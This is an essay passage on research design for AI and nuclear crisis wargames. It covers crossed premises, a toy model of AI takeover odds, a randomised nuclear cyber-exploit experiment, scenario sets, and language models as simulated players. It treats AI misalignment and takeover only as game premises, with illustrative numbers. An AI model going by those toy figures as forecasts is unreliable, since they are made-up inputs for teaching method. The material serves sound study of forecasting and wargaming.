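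CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on crisis games from early 2023 that tested a single premise about AI in a randomised trial. The players, who had at least ten years of experience in national security, received different information about how far a rival great power had built AI into its national security institutions. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. This is evidence against the expectation that an AI premise will dominate every crisis, although the games were about AI as a tool of government and not about an AI that might take over. The trial was also small, so it could have missed a real effect.

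### Crossing two premises

Changing one premise at a time can mislead if its effect depends on another, as with the missile in CSIS's Taiwan games. The toy model has the same property. In it, the chance of takeover is m × (1 − q), where m is the designers' odds that the AI is misaligned and q is the share of groups that pause. If q is 0.3, raising m from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 42 percentage points to the takeover rate. If q is 0.1, the same change adds 54 points. A crossed design tries every combination:

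| | Players pause in 10% of runs | Players pause in 30% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| AI misaligned in 20% of runs | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| AI misaligned in 80% of runs | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The average of the four rates is 0.40. Choosing the high or low value of m moves the rate up or down from there by 0.24 on average, and choosing the high or low value of q moves it by 0.05. These two effects don't quite add up to the numbers in the table, and the remaining 0.03 is the interaction, the part that depends on the combination. Statisticians compare such effects by squaring them:

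0.24² + 0.05² + 0.03² = 0.0576 + 0.0025 + 0.0009 = 0.061

The designers' m therefore accounts for about 94% of the variance among the four rates, the players' q for about 4%, and the interaction for the remaining 1.5%.

The players' share of the variance depends on how widely m and q vary. In this table m varies by 0.6 and q by only 0.2, so a small share for the players doesn't show that they hardly matter. Suppose another team of designers agrees that m lies between 0.4 and 0.6 but recruits groups so different that some pause 10% of the time and others 90%. The four rates are then 0.36, 0.04, 0.54 and 0.06. The players account for about 91% of the variance and the designers' odds for about 6%, although the formula hasn't changed.

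A premise's share of the variance therefore means little without the ranges used to calculate it. The range for m should match how much informed people disagree about it, and the range for q should match how much real groups differ. If a designer picks extreme values for one premise and cautious values for another, the first will look more important whether or not it is.

The 94% also describes takeover rates, which can't be seen in a single run because each run either ends in takeover or doesn't. In the first table, differences between the four combinations account for only about a quarter of the variation among individual runs. The rest comes from dice rolls and whether the group pauses, so even a premise that explains most of the variation in takeover rates may be hard to detect in ten or twenty runs.

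Designers can't set q directly either, because the game is run to observe how often players choose to pause. But they can change something that may influence q, for instance by giving only half the groups an alarming safety report.

### A randomised nuclear crisis

Schneider and colleagues ran a crossed design with human players. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of Our State, which was in a dispute over a border region with Other State, an equally strong nuclear neighbour. The designers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. The first group had an exploit, a way to hack Other State's nuclear command system and cut off its ability to launch. The second had a vulnerability, meaning Other State could do the same to them. The third had both, and the control group had neither.

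In all, 580 people played in 115 teams, at events in places including Norway, Argentina, Thailand and Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. More than half described themselves as senior professionals with at least 15 years of experience. In about three hours, most teams dealt with an uprising in the border region and then with a full invasion. For each crisis, they wrote a plan and chose from a list of 16 actions, and each player filled in a survey about the reasons for the team's decisions.

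Nobody adjudicated, no opponent replied to the plans, and the second crisis didn't depend on what the team had done in the first. Differences between facilitators therefore couldn't explain differences between groups. But because the experiment recorded teams' decisions without determining how the crises ended, it could measure something like q in the toy model but not the takeover rate.

| Group | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
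|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28% | 0% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Both | 38% | 11% |

The vulnerable teams didn't strike first, although many scholars had expected a vulnerable country to do so for fear of losing the ability to strike. Among players with only the vulnerability, 60% in the first crisis and 48% in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. The exploit was more dangerous, because teams that had one tended to combine it with other attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

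The crossed design helps to show which of these differences to trust. If each group had about 28 teams, six teams with only an exploit used nuclear weapons, as did three with both an exploit and a vulnerability. No other teams did. If having an exploit made no difference, the chance that all nine would be teams with one is about 1 in 700. The evidence that being vulnerable restrained teams with an exploit is much weaker, because a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur by luck nearly half the time.

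Players didn't always accept the premises they were given. In the second crisis, a little over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway, and many made it central, although according to their handout they had no access to the enemy's system. This contaminated the control group, so the real effect of having an exploit may be larger than the measured one.

AI crisis games would probably have the same problem. A designer can announce that takeoff will last ten years, but players who expect it to last one year may still act on that expectation. Designers could detect this by surveying players after each round about how much time they thought they had.

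Random assignment also can't test a premise that every team shares. The designers made the exploit very powerful, reasoning that if it had no effect, they could rule out weaker ones. But it did have an effect, which leaves open whether a weaker one would. They admitted that such a weapon is unlikely to exist unless a country has built a highly centralised command system with few backups. Schneider (2026) has since argued in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that earlier work overlooked the structure of command networks. She thinks highly centralised ones can tempt a country to escalate deliberately, while complex ones that mix nuclear and conventional functions make accidental or inadvertent use more likely. To test that with players, designers would have to cross network structure with the other two premises, which would require eight groups instead of four.

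Schneider and colleagues faced the same limit. They wondered whether the results would change if one country were militarily stronger, but they didn't have enough teams to add this as a third premise. They asked about it in the survey instead, and at least 40% of respondents thought an unequal contest would have increased their use of cyber operations. What people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they do in a game, but it is much easier to collect.

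Survey experiments save even more. Researchers give each respondent a short written scenario, randomly vary one detail and ask what they would do. Goldblum helped to develop SIGNAL, an experimental wargame about low-yield and other specialised nuclear weapons, and compared its results with those of a survey based on situations from the game. Surveys can reach many more people, but respondents may pay less attention. When Schneider and colleagues tested understanding of their scenario, 97.5% of players in an online version of the game answered correctly, compared with 73% of survey respondents.

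Researchers could run a similar AI game in which half the teams have nine months before superintelligence and the other half have 36. Within each half, they could tell half the teams that the chance of misalignment is 20% and the others that it is 80%. With 28 teams of five in each of the four groups, the game would need 560 people. Adding two more premises with two settings each would make 16 groups and require 2,240 people.

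### Drawing premises from a distribution

When there are too many premises to test in every combination, designers can draw new values for each run. The AI Futures exercise already does this for the AI's goals. It could also draw the takeoff speed from the wide range its authors consider plausible. After enough runs, analysts could see whether treaties fail at most speeds or only at the fastest.

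Drawing a value at random for each run can also reveal problems that a single middle value hides. Suppose forecasters think superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in six months or in 42 months. The average is 24 months, which gives players who start promptly enough time to finish an inspection regime that takes 18 months. If the designers draw the date instead, superintelligence arrives at six months in about half the runs, before anyone could have finished the regime.

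But the distribution is itself a premise, because the takeover rate still depends on the average value of m designers draw. Designers should therefore publish the values drawn for each run, so that readers can give more weight to the runs they find plausible. Drawing each value separately can also produce combinations that nobody believes in, such as a very fast takeoff in a world with almost no chips.

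If 30 runs varied in takeoff speed, misalignment and the number of companies, hardly any two would be alike. Computer models can cover far more cases than human players could. RAND researchers designed a game-theoretic model of conflict in space to find the conditions that support deterrence. According to War on the Rocks, a program to examine thousands of cases would have been costly, so they first wanted to make sure the model was accurate. However, the choices such a program simulates come from the modellers' beliefs about what people would do.

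### Choosing very different scenarios

Designers can also write a few scenarios that differ as much as possible and run the game in each. The Centre for Future Generations developed such a set between August 2024 and April 2025. It began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether one developer is at least a year ahead. These have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest and revised them with outside experts. This produced five scenarios, each with two endings.

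A set of scenarios like this can show which advice depends on fast AI progress. In Plateau, progress stalls and talk of an arms race between America and China fades. Yet in one of its endings, people remove the safeguards from a freely available model, and hackers use it to overwhelm shops, logistics networks and local governments. If players ask for better cyberdefences both in Plateau and in a scenario with an intelligence explosion, but want to nationalise the leading company only in the second, then only the advice to nationalise depends on fast progress.

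The two Plateau endings differ mainly because a company's last enormous training run disappoints in the peaceful ending and succeeds in the chaotic one. In a game that began after that run, its result would be a premise, so players couldn't claim credit for the peaceful ending.

The choice of scenarios can also build in conclusions. The Centre left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Such models therefore always lead to misuse in the scenarios because of that decision, so the pattern is not a finding. The Centre also chose not to give the scenarios probabilities, so the number of bad endings can't be used to estimate how likely a bad ending is.

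*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a quicker version. In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office gathered about 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa for a day. The organisers combined five possible rates of AI progress, two levels of human control over AI (high and low), and three possible numbers of leading developers. They chose five of the 30 resulting combinations.

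Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. Superintelligence arrives by 2030 in three of the five scenarios. In two of those three, people can control it, which they consider highly unlikely but include because some companies and policymakers are hoping for it. In another scenario, AI progress stalls, which they also think unlikely but use as a lower bound.

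Cass-Beggs and da Mota's main finding is that governments must prepare for the full range of scenarios, including superintelligence within five years. The workshop could help participants see what such preparation would involve, but it couldn't test whether those scenarios deserved attention, because the organisers had already selected them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also argue, without relying on the workshop, that even a 5% chance of such AI would justify preparing, given what is at stake.

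### When different games agree

The Vietnam games of the 1960s reached similar findings with different designs. The biologist Richard Levins made the general case for trusting such agreement in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every model of nature simplifies, so a result may come from the simplification and not from nature. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. A result that they all share probably doesn't depend on the details of any one model.

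Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models doesn't establish that a result is true. If all the models imply the same result, it must be true if at least one of them is true, but it may be false if none of them is. The models may also agree because they share an assumption, in which case their agreement is evidence about what the assumption implies, not about the world.

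Many AI crisis games share premises, so a result that recurs across them may come from those premises. The AI Futures exercise, Intelligence Rising and RAND's Two Moonshots use different roles, timekeeping and ways of deciding what happens, so a result common to all three is unlikely to come from a feature of just one, such as Intelligence Rising's dice. But in all three, America and China compete over AI. If players in all three put speed ahead of safety, that rivalry could be the reason each time.

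When several games share a premise, their agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and a game supports the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. One supportive game should raise her estimate to 67%, and three independent supportive games should raise it to 89%. But if a shared premise means that the second and third games will always agree with the first, her estimate should stay at 67%.

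The scenario sets aren't independent either. The Centre for Future Generations used computing projections from *AI 2027* as an upper bound and consulted Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote it. It also consulted Cass-Beggs, who helped to run the Ottawa workshop. These may be the right people to ask, but an idea that appears in all three sets isn't three independent pieces of evidence.

A shared premise does no harm if it is true, and America and China do compete over AI. But the games also tend to give other countries little power, and their rules or opening scenes may imply that coming second is a disaster. Designers could test these assumptions by running the same game in Plateau, or in a world where American and Chinese inspectors already work in each other's data centres. If companies still leave safety until late, that result doesn't depend on competition between the two countries. If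 companies no longer delay safety work, the designers have a conditional finding about the effects of rivalry, which is more useful than a general claim about human nature.

### Language models as players

Most of these methods need more runs than people have time to play. Language models can play without breaks, and running each of the Centre's 512 combinations 100 times would take only 51,200 games. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), a report in the CIA's journal, describes software that could do this. In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, built Snow Globe so that language models can play, advise, invent events and judge results in open-ended games. The software can also run the same game repeatedly without people.

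Researchers can give each player a persona, such as an aggressor, a pacifist or a particular historical leader. Brennan and colleagues found across several experiments that personas can significantly change the course of a game. A designer could therefore vary the players as well as the scenario, and do so far more precisely than by inviting different people to play.

But the model may not follow the persona it is given. In tests, Mistral 7B, a small model, often favoured negotiation even when its persona called for something else. The larger GPT-3.5 did this less. Suppose aggressive leaders should choose force 60% of the time and cautious ones 10%, but the model negotiates instead in half of those cases. It will then choose force 30% and 5% of the time, and the measured effect of the leader's character will fall from 50 percentage points to 25.

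More runs don't correct such a bias. After 1,000 runs, the estimate for the aggressive leader would be 30%, give or take about three points, still half the true figure. The narrow margin might make the result look more trustworthy.

The model's training therefore adds premises that no one has listed. Developers train models to be helpful and to avoid encouraging harm, which may make the models poor at playing reckless leaders. The training text can include published AI scenarios and arguments about them, so a model playing a company's chief executive may follow a story from that text, just as people who have read *AI 2027* may follow its story. Brennan and colleagues also based some of their historical leaders on public descriptions from sites such as Wikipedia, which adds the opinions of their writers.

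The model adds some premises during play. In one Snow Globe game, the countries had fictional names and very little background, and the model supplied plausible details about their role in the crisis. Brennan and colleagues consider this invention an advantage in a wargame, and it does keep the story moving. But it is a problem for an experiment, because two runs that began with the same facts may have different ones by the second round. Researchers would need to save every invented fact and check whether it influenced the ending.

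Repeated runs may also be too similar. When the team tried to personalise AI assistants for individual users, the assistants behaved surprisingly alike. If runs by one model have a correlation of even 0.1, then 500 of them carry about as much information about players in general as ten independent runs. Using several models from different developers helps, though models trained on much the same text may still behave alike.

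Human games are also open to this influence when players use AI assistants. In April 2025, six people played a Snow Globe game with assistants running on GPT-4o, and three-quarters of those who answered a survey said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Those suggestions may have improved their plans, but they also make it harder to tell whether an idea came from the players or from the model's training.

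The models in that report are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may follow a persona much more faithfully. Researchers can check this by giving a model a game that people have already played. In the earlier experiment with a two-move wargame, models matched human choices on only about half of the possible actions. The nuclear game would be a more useful test because its premises varied. A good substitute for human players should use nuclear weapons more often when it has an exploit and become more restrained when it has only a vulnerability. However, the results have been public since 2023, so a model might reproduce them from memory. A new version with different countries and a different weapon would be a fairer test.

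Until a model passes such tests, researchers can use it to choose which games to play with people. They might simulate 200 variants of a crisis and find that the ending depends mostly on the takeoff speed and on whether a pause can be verified. They could then have human teams play each combination of those two premises. The model might still miss a premise that matters only to people, such as the fear of looking weak in front of colleagues, so researchers should also test one or two premises that made little difference in the simulated games.
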